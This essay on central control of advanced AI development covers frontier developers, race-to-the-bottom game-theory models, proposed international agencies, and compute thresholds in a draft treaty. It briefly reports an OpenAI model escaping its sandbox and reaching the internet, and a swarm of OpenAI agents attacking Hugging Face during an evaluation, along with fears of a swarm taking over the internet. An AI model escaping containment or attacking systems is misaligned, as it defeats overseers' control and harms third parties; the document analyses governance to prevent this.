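# Central control of advanced AI development and the problem of opaque deployment

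## What it would take for one organisation to control AI development

Central control of advanced AI development is the idea that one organisation, rather than several competing companies, should decide who builds the most capable AI systems, how fast, and which safeguards must be in place first. Supporters argue that the technology is advancing too fast for rivals to manage safely while each fears falling behind. Critics answer that such an organisation would hold too much power. Some also see a more immediate problem in the powerful systems that companies already use and sell but outsiders cannot examine. Proposals range from companies agreeing on safety standards and otherwise carrying on as before to governments creating a single laboratory and forbidding everyone else to do the same work.

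### Who trains frontier models, and under whose authority

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company or laboratory that trains such models. The main American frontier developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind makes Gemini; Meta; and SpaceX, which makes Grok. China has its own developers, including DeepSeek.

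The American developers are all companies, and each answers first to its own board. Two of them have unusual legal forms. Anthropic's chief executive told a US Senate subcommittee that it is a public benefit corporation (Amodei 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). Directors of such a company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI says that a nonprofit "oversees and controls" its for-profit business. Both companies may soon answer to stock-market investors as well. *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff* (Ghaffary and Metz, September 2026) reports that both have filed confidential paperwork to go public.

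Each company decides whether to train and release its own models. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet. On 30 November Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes both as the companies' own decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that no security incident had prompted the company's delay.

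The US government has mostly asked AI companies to cooperate. It relies on voluntary testing of new models before release, according to Inc. Russia, a business magazine. In September 2026 six companies (the five above and the chip maker Nvidia) signed an accord at the White House, but the Argentine news site Infobae points out that the accord contains no way to enforce it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but according to Infobae it has ruled out seeking new legislation.

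One partial exception occurred in June 2026. Inc. Russia reports that the government placed export restrictions on Anthropic because of suspected vulnerabilities in its model Fable, and that Anthropic temporarily closed access to the model. So a government can restrict access to a model that a company already offers to customers, but an export restriction only governs who may receive a model and gives officials no say over what the company trains next.

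### What there is to control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at the same work. Many arguments for central control depend on the step from AGI to superintelligence. Because intellectual work includes AI research, an AGI might help to build a better successor, which might do the same. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and some of them expect that it could turn a small lead into a very large one.

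Developers need computing power, or compute, to build advanced AI. People measure it either in floating-point operations (FLOP) or in chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Some developers let anyone download their model's weights, which makes the model open-weight.

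Compute and weights require different kinds of control. Chips are physical goods made by few companies, and a large data centre is hard to hide, so an authority can hope to count chips or block their sale. Weights are a file, and once a copy has been published or stolen, nobody can reliably retrieve it.

The distinction between external and internal deployment also matters. External deployment means making a model available to customers or the public. Internal deployment means a developer's use of a model in its own work, whether or not it ever releases the model. A rule that takes effect only at release does not cover internal use, and the companies themselves no longer treat internal use as the safe stage. OpenAI wrote in an August 2026 post, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models'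 capability. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the model behind the training slowdown, which OpenAI had not released, had escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment in which a developer tests a system.

Transparency means supplying accurate information about a model or developer to a named audience, which may be the public, a regulator, an auditor or a rival. The definition includes the audience because information that is right to give to one may be wrong to give to another. An inspector might reasonably ask to examine a model's weights, but publishing them would give the model to everyone, including the people the inspector was trying to keep it from. A claim that a company is transparent is therefore incomplete unless it specifies to whom and about what.

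### Centralisation, coordination and four kinds of organisation

Centralisation reduces the number of organisations that develop frontier models, in the extreme case to one. Under coordination, developers stay separate but follow common rules. People often argue for one approach with reasons that support only the other. For example, if the worry is that a cautious developer will lose ground to a careless one, a common rule that everyone follows would address it without a merger. A merger would address it only if no serious competitor stayed outside.

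*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions that an international body might perform. Four concern research and its spread: supporting safety research, building consensus about opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and distributing access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping developers to apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as compute. The paper gives setting standards a "yes" for contributing to safe development, but gives only a "maybe" to monitoring compliance, controlling inputs, and developing frontier AI jointly. It rates monitoring and input controls more highly for managing rivalry between states.

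From these functions one can assemble four kinds of organisation, which the later sections take up in turn.

A standards body writes rules for developers who accept them. It may be an intergovernmental organisation, like the International Civil Aviation Organization, or a body that an industry funds and runs itself, like the one OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning.

An inspectorate has the right to enter sites, examine records and test models to learn whether developers keep the rules. The usual template is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Ho and colleagues propose a single organisation to set standards and monitor compliance. This section treats the two functions separately because a body can easily write rules without having any power to check compliance.

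A joint project is one organisation, owned by several states or companies, that itself develops advanced AI. In its weaker form, it works alongside private developers. Its advocates usually point to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that many states fund together, but "a CERN for AI" has meant more than one thing. Ho and colleagues cite CERN as a precedent for a project that would do safety research and need access to other people's models. They worry that the project might not get enough access and could draw safety researchers away from the laboratories that make frontier models.

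In its strongest form, the joint project has a legal monopoly, with governments forbidding anyone else to train models above some level. After the Second World War, the United States proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear technology, in which an international Atomic Development Authority would own dangerous nuclear activities, but the authority was never created. A monopoly of this kind needs inspectors to check whether others are breaking the ban.

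### Four capacities

Names and charters reveal little about how much an organisation could control, so the later sections ask about four capacities.

Withholding is the ability to deny others what they need to develop AI, chiefly compute and model weights. States already withhold some of these things. Ho and colleagues cite the American, Japanese and Dutch export controls that stop the sale of certain AI chips and chip-making equipment to China.

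Seeing is the capacity to know what developers are doing, including with models that they have not released. A proposal from OpenAI shows how much can hang on it. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, called on developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, with proof of safeguards before each step up. As a measure they suggested perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity scores how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words) it is

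exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one tenth would score 10, and a lower score is better. The arithmetic is simple, but the comparison is not. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI also computes its scores on internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

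To stop AI development, an organisation must be able to order a halt and enforce it. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should lie, who would check that developers keep to it, or what would follow if one did not. On the same day, Amodei proposed a law under which public agencies or licensed testers could block the training or deployment of a model. Both proposals call for developers to prove their safeguards before they go further, but only Amodei's would allow somebody outside the companies to refuse permission.

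The organisation is answerable only if somebody, such as a court, a legislature, member states or shareholders, can question and overturn its decisions, however good its leaders' intentions are.

The table sets out what each kind of organisation would have if its founders gave it the usual powers and no more.

| Organisation | Withholding | Seeing | Stopping | Answerable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
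| Standards body | None | What members agree to show | Penalties or expulsion for members | Its members, or the states behind it |
| Inspectorate | Only if states let it oversee chips or weights | Entry, records and tests | Reports a breach; states must act on it | Member states |
| Joint project beside private developers | Its own chips and weights | Its own work | Its own work | Its owners |
| Joint project with a legal monopoly | A ban on everyone else | Its own work, plus a search for hidden projects | Its own work, plus the force of law against others | Its owners |

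The options are ordered by how much AI development the organisation does itself, from least to most, but its control over others does not rise steadily in that order. A joint project that runs alongside private developers, for example, might cost an enormous amount and still have less control over those competitors than a modest inspectorate would.

### The three outcomes that Altman described

In the week of 13 October 2026, Altman described to OpenAI's staff three ways the contest for superintelligence might end, according to The Information, a subscription technology news outlet that cited unnamed people familiar with the talk. The Brazilian newspaper Correio do Estado dates the report to 19 October. The Information's newsletter *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* describes the three as proposals that the industry has discussed. Other outlets have repeated the report without naming any source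 of their own, so their agreement adds little evidence that it is accurate.

One outcome was an international agency modelled on the IAEA, which would audit the most powerful systems before release and monitor the world's use of compute. According to Inc. Russia, it would depend on the cooperation of countries that build frontier models, including China. OpenAI's leaders had proposed something similar in May 2023. The Decoder's *openai bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reports that they also wanted the limits and goals of such systems to be decided democratically.

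Altman called another outcome the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who raised the idea of a CERN for AI about a decade ago. The leading laboratories would merge, or work together in one place, and supply models to the participating countries. This would end their rivalry, and with it the incentive to release ever stronger systems without enough safeguards. Whether the joint project would have a monopoly depends on what would happen to a developer that stayed out, which the retellings leave open.

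The remaining outcome needs no agreement. A single developer builds AI that improves itself. The developer then gains overwhelming economic power and uses it to "melt everyone else's GPUs", which Correio do Estado interprets as cutting rivals off from compute, not necessarily physical destruction. Altman named this outcome the "Eliezer plan" after Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety theorist. Such a company would have great power to withhold AI and stop its development, and nobody outside it could hold it to account.

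Altman reportedly favoured the agency, though accounts differ on how firmly. Correio do Estado writes only that he appeared to support it. He said of the single winner, "Obviously I think that one's terrible," according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, and explained that he had included it for completeness. That view fits what he and his company have said in public. OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* rejects power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals", a standard that a merger of the leading laboratories would also have trouble meeting.

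None of this commits OpenAI to the agency. Infobae reports that the company means to choose within a year which outcome to promote. In the same talk, according to Inc. Russia, Altman complained that hardly any of the proposals to limit the speed of AI development were workable, and he told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to its rivals in the meantime.

### The objection from missing information

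All three outcomes answer the question of who should be in charge, but some critics think it is too early to ask that. Companies already deploy systems that nobody outside can inspect in any depth. A customer can question a released model but cannot examine its weights, its training records or the logs of what it has done inside the company, and cannot even question a model used only internally. Developers also lack information about one another. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals keep comparable standards. An agency with full legal power to halt a dangerous training run would still have to find out that the run was under way, so control may fail for lack of information before it fails for lack of authority. Information would not be enough, however.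 Anthropic has supported state laws that make companies publish their safety practices, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is "no longer sufficient" and that governments must do more. A government that takes on this larger role will still depend, at least at first, on what the companies choose to tell it.

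## Why fast progress and competition are said to call for central control

The argument for central control begins with the claim that competition leads even well-meaning developers to take fewer precautions than they would if working alone. Whoever first builds a much more capable system can expect most of the profit, and perhaps a lasting lead if that system helps to build its successor. Precautions take time, because testing a model, protecting its weights and investigating strange behaviour occupy people and chips that could be improving the next model. A developer that skips some of this work gains on its rivals, and its rivals have the same incentive to skip it.

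Fast progress gives lawmakers and safety researchers less time to respond. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points out that within four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his worry that "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly". Supporters of central control argue that an organisation without competitors could wait for the laws and the research to catch up.

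Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier, said that AI companies were underinvesting in safety. Their accounts are good evidence of how the work feels from inside, but they don't establish whether competition causes the underinvestment. A developer might also skimp on precautions because it thinks the danger is small.

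### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) isolates the effect of competition by assuming that every team weighs the danger correctly. In its model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ. Each then chooses a level of precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

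A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity" towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who builds the AI, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Giving up all precautions adds at most one point to a team's score. How much that point matters depends on µ, the maximum capability. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, one point will rarely change the outcome, but if they range from 0 to 1, it often will.

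Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own precautions. The answer depends on what the teams know:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses s = µ/(en), or complete safety if µ is at least en.
- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), or complete safety if x is at least en − e + 1.
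- If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, or complete safety if Δ is at least e.

The formula for public capabilities comes from comparing the runner-up's two options. If the leader takes precautions s, the runner-up must cut its own precautions to s − Δ to catch up, and its AI would then work with probability s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. The two options are equally good when s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives s = Δ/e. If the leader were any more careful than this, the runner-up would do better to overtake.

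### Two teams, with numbers

Let µ = 2 and e = 1, and suppose that two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. If both capabilities are public, the leader's precautions only match its lead of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader's precautions are 1.5/2 = 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%, so in this case the teams are better off not knowing how close they are.

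If the runner-up's capability is instead 0.3 and capabilities are public, the leader knows it is 1.2 ahead and can choose complete safety. If it knew only its own capability, it would again choose a safety level of 0.75 and run an unnecessary 25% risk. Knowing a rival's capability therefore lowers the risk when one team is far ahead and raises it when the race is close.

Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have, the formulas give these chances of disaster for µ = 2:

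| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every row. This part of the result favours centralisation most directly, but it has an exception. When teams know only their own capability and µ is large, extra teams reduce the risk. At µ = 10 and e = 1, the formula gives a risk of 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Only a team of low capability takes risks in that situation, and such a team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

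The authors conclude, to their own surprise, that everyone is safest when no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capabilities or their rivals' as well depends on µ and enmity. When both are low, it can be safer for them to know both.

In equilibrium, the most capable team wins in all three situations, just as it would if every team took complete precautions. Cutting corners therefore adds danger without changing who wins, which matters for the choice between a merger and a common rule. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, a 2021 paper that builds on the same model, gives a formula for each team's expected gain. For two teams with e = 1, this gain is half the winner's average level of safety. With µ = 2 and each team knowing only its own capability, the gain is one third. It would be one half if both teams had to take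 complete precautions.

### Luck, and what rivals should know

Real research involves luck, so the more capable team doesn't always win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend the model to allow for this. They consider two states with scores k₁ and k₂, and give the first state a probability of winning equal to

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

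The number m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m = 1 and a 73% chance when m = 10. As m grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100% and the model reduces to that of Armstrong and colleagues.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in precautions raises the chance of victory by more. In a simulation with enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is above about 6, and safer when it is below. The earlier paper's warning about information therefore holds for races in which a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

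The paper illustrates the two effects with cases from the Cold War. In the 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, and the United States, believing that it was behind, built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 the Americans had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. If the United States had known the true numbers, it might have felt less pressure. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, increased the pressure by showing the Americans that a rival was just ahead, and they began to treat their neglected satellite programme as urgent. These cases make the mechanism plausible but don't test it, because they were chosen to fit the model's categories.

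It's not obvious where frontier AI falls on this scale. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races become more decisive in their final stages, as researchers grow more certain of what will work. A developer who thinks self-improving AI is close, and that the first to reach it will keep a permanent lead, believes m is high. On that view, publishing exactly how close each laboratory is to self-improving AI could do harm.

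But the information in these race models is about capability. A developer could prove to an inspector that it protects its weights and tests its models without telling competitors how capable its next model will be. OpenAI complains that it cannot tell whether rivals keep comparable standards. Those standards are precautions, and the race models don't imply that OpenAI would be better off not knowing about them.

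Secrecy about capabilities also causes problems when developers try to agree on a pace. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance. They race perpetually when the risk is low, but not when it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to sustain a slower pace, presumably because neither can tell whether the other is keeping to it. This problem can't arise in the 2013 model because each team makes a single choice and there are no agreements.

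### Which assumptions carry the result

In the original model, only the winner's precautions determine whether there is a disaster, which may be too optimistic. A developer can cause damage well before anyone wins the race. In July 2026, for example, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's precautions count. Each state then has less reason to be careful, because it bears the full burden of its precautions but controls only part of the danger. If enmity is at its maximum and both sides contribute equally to the risk, precautions can fall to half of what they would otherwise be, at least when neither side knows its own capability.

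Teams in the model also cannot wait. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two competitors who decide in each period whether to deploy a technology now or hold off until they understand it better. They find that a closer race can raise or lower the shared risk. A competitor that is far behind gives up. One that is behind but still capable, and that hates to lose, may gamble on an unsafe version because it has no other way to win, so the risk falls if it catches up. When enmity is only moderate, the laggard is more patient, and the risk rises if it catches up.

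A merger of the leading companies would leave another competitor in second place, and if that competitor were capable and hostile, the merger could make it more reckless. Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can increase the total risk, because competitors are tempted to deploy a more powerful version of a technology when it becomes somewhat safer. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements reduce the risk.

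The assumption that precautions always reduce performance seems the most open to dispute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but describes a "Race to the Top" that counters it. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he's right, a precaution can help a developer compete by attracting staff or customers.

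The strength of this effect is unclear, since the evidence is Amodei's own account of recruiting. He also admits a tension, because the strategy works best for the leading company, but being in the lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is running both races at once, which is a bad trade-off for anyone who thinks even Anthropic's precautions are inadequate. This objection seems fair, since competition for talent might bring every company up to the industry's best practice without making that practice good enough.

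### What developers did in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm could attempt. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

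He writes in the essay that when people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to teach anyone much about deception or loss of control. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he thinks an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, independent testers with access like that of employees, and proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate on standards and pace. He did not promise that Anthropic would slow down by itself. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that this coordination would need an antitrust exemption from the American government, and that every measure that would slow development depended on somebody else.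 One would expect this from a developer in a race, since it would like everyone to go slower but is reluctant to go first.

Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right." But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk then qualified his support, saying that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release what they developed. Withholding releases does little to slow a race towards self-improving AI, because that race depends on companies using their models internally.

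Governments were less receptive to a slowdown. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected one on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) explains the underlying logic: if a state measures its security by its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, pausing alone always makes it less secure.

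Anthropic postponed its next training run by six weeks or more, from November to January, without waiting for anyone else to act. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow, while small-scale research continued. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, paused the general release of new ones, and used the delay to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei, its CEO, wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

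Outsiders cannot easily judge how much restraint this represents. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in October, and it released two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. The blogger still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's prospectus also warned that safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors.

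OpenAI had just lost control of a system when it paused in September, and a company in that position may pause to protect itself, whatever its rivals are doing. Anthropic says it had no such reason, so its delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint.

Neither is strong evidence against a race. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that is far enough ahead gives up some of its lead to take precautions. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei described something similar in October, writing that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back the model Mythos from February to June. Losing six weeks is a real setback, but a leading company could survive it. Altman had told his staff that OpenAI was no more willing to lose ground. The companies therefore appear to be racing while also restraining themselves, each for about as long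 as it thinks it can without falling too far behind. Stronger evidence against a race would be a company continuing a pause after a rival had overtaken it.

### How much faster progress has become

The best recent evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models and has been examining Anthropic's since October. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. If that rate held, the models would improve nearly as much during the passage of a law that took two years to pass as they would in four years without AI's help.

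That is only one measurement at one company, and a doubling is far short of an explosion. Amodei says that AI cannot yet build its successor without human intervention and understanding, but thinks it soon could. In September he claimed that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer. That claim is harder to assess, because he knows far more about his company than any outsider but was also arguing for a policy.

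Claims about speed can also intensify the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that developers who believe in rapid and certain progress will treat the race as decisive and cut more corners, so unfounded hype would itself raise the risk. They wrote in 2023 that most experts put human-level AI decades away, and events since then have made that example look dated, but the mechanism doesn't depend on it.

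Speed and competition are separate problems, although people often discuss them as one. AI research could speed itself up even inside a single organisation with no competitors. A monopoly could slow down, but its owners might still be impatient for profits, cures or military power. A compulsory waiting period between generations of models would limit speed directly, regardless of the number of developers.

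### Removing the race without merging the developers

Armstrong and colleagues favour mergers as the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. To reduce enmity, they suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. They also mention agreements that would let teams leave the equilibrium altogether. Their model gives some support to such agreements, because if a rule imposed complete precautions on every team, the same team would still win and its AI would be safe.

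Getting developers to keep such a rule is difficult, and how difficult depends on the payoffs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a case in which two developers are each either always safe or always unsafe. If both are safe, each earns 59 points. If only one is safe, it earns 5.4, while the unsafe one loses everything with probability p and otherwise earns 121.6. If both are unsafe, each earns 68(1 − p) on average.

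When p is below about 0.52, each developer does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, so a promise alone won't hold. When p is above about 0.92, each does better by being safe. In between, each does better by matching the other's choice, so two developers in that range need good reason to believe each other more than they need a common owner or much punishment. The exact thresholds come from invented payoffs, and only the careless developer bears the loss in this model, whereas an AI disaster might harm everyone.

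Below the lower threshold, a rule needs penalties and somebody to detect breaches. *To regulate or not* (2019) adds detection to a model of a race in which teams share a market in proportion to their speed. An unsafe team that is caught earns nothing that round. If the market is worth 4, precautions cost 1, and unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, two safe teams earn 1 each. If one of them turns unsafe, it earns 2.4 when undetected, so it earns less on average that round than by staying safe once the chance of detection exceeds about 58%.

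Agreements can also offer rewards. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, such a pact can enforce itself because each side does better by keeping it.

The race argument therefore makes a good case for changing developers' incentives, but a weaker one for merging all developers into a single organization. A merger does have an advantage over a rule, because former rivals no longer need to catch one another cheating, but this applies only to the developers who join.

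## Whether other developers could be kept out

A merger of the leading laboratories would gain little time if somebody outside it could soon train a comparable model. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* lists a monopoly, in law or in practice, as one of two features that would bring most of the gains from a joint project. Nobody has such a monopoly today. Getting one would depend on how hard frontier models are to build and whether an authority could stop those able to build them.

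### What keeps the field small

Training a frontier model takes more computing power than most organisations can afford. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training took 6.6×10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 and 5×10²⁶ for Grok 4, though it labels both figures speculative. Both models date from the summer of 2025, and Epoch's table has no estimates for the leading closed models of 2026.

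*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a price of about $500,000 for 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a common AI chip. At that price and the paper's assumed working speed, a developer finishing a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would need about 59,000 chips, costing $1.8 billion. The developer could use the chips again or rent them, so this is more than the cost of one run, but it leaves out the buildings, the power supply and failed experiments.

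Chips also come from very few companies. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors inside them. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and two or three firms dominate the supply of the special memory that AI chips need. China has an emerging supply chain, which weakens this bottleneck but has not yet removed it.

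METR found that AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic. This kind of speedup could give the leading developer a growing advantage, but the leader might not keep it, since the AI might discover how to train a good model with fewer chips.

### What lets others catch up

Developers get much more out of each operation than they did three years ago. Training GPT-4 took about 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model from December 2025, took a fifth of that but scores about 20 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Published research accounts for some of these savings. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind most language models, for anyone to use. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2.

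Outsiders can use open-weight models without having to train their own. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had put the lag at three months and 7 points, so open models were not obviously catching up.

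The true lag may be longer. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch AI's figure, the lag would be nearly eight months. The post also notes that testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that may degrade their performance, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

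Even eight months is a short lead for an organisation that wants time to solve safety problems. The lead might last longer if the leaders slowed down, because some followers improve their models through distillation (training them on the outputs of stronger models). If the leaders stopped advancing, these followers would have nothing new to copy.

Another developer could catch up immediately by stealing a frontier model's weights, but would still need a great deal of compute to build the model's successor. This is one reason proposals to keep others out focus on chips.

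### Control through compute, step by step

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines a compute threshold as the amount of compute above which somebody could break an agreement. The authority has to verify all compute above that amount. The most detailed plan for doing so is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead it, and a technical body answering to both would coordinate the checks.

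The authority would first decide which chips to regulate. The draft measures every AI chip against the H100, which performs 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to their installation in a registered data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

The next step is to register the chips. Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move the small ones into larger sites and submit a list of chips with their locations and, where available, serial numbers. They would update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Private owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

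Then the authority sets limits on training:

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval in advance, approved techniques only, monitoring during the run |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

For a run in the monitored band, the developer would hand over its code, give supervised access to its data and estimate the compute in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing.

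These limits are strict. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8×10²⁴ FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate, nearly six times the ban's threshold. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* justifies the caution on the grounds that it is uncertain how much compute a dangerous model would need. *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a milder design, in which crossing a threshold triggers audits and a network of government institutes can pause development if the risks are unacceptable.

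The draft's cluster limit supports its training limit. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small unregistered cluster could do permitted work but would be a slow way to break the training limit. A hundred such clusters working together could reach 10²⁴ in a week if they lost no speed to communication, so the draft forbids owners from networking small clusters into a large one.

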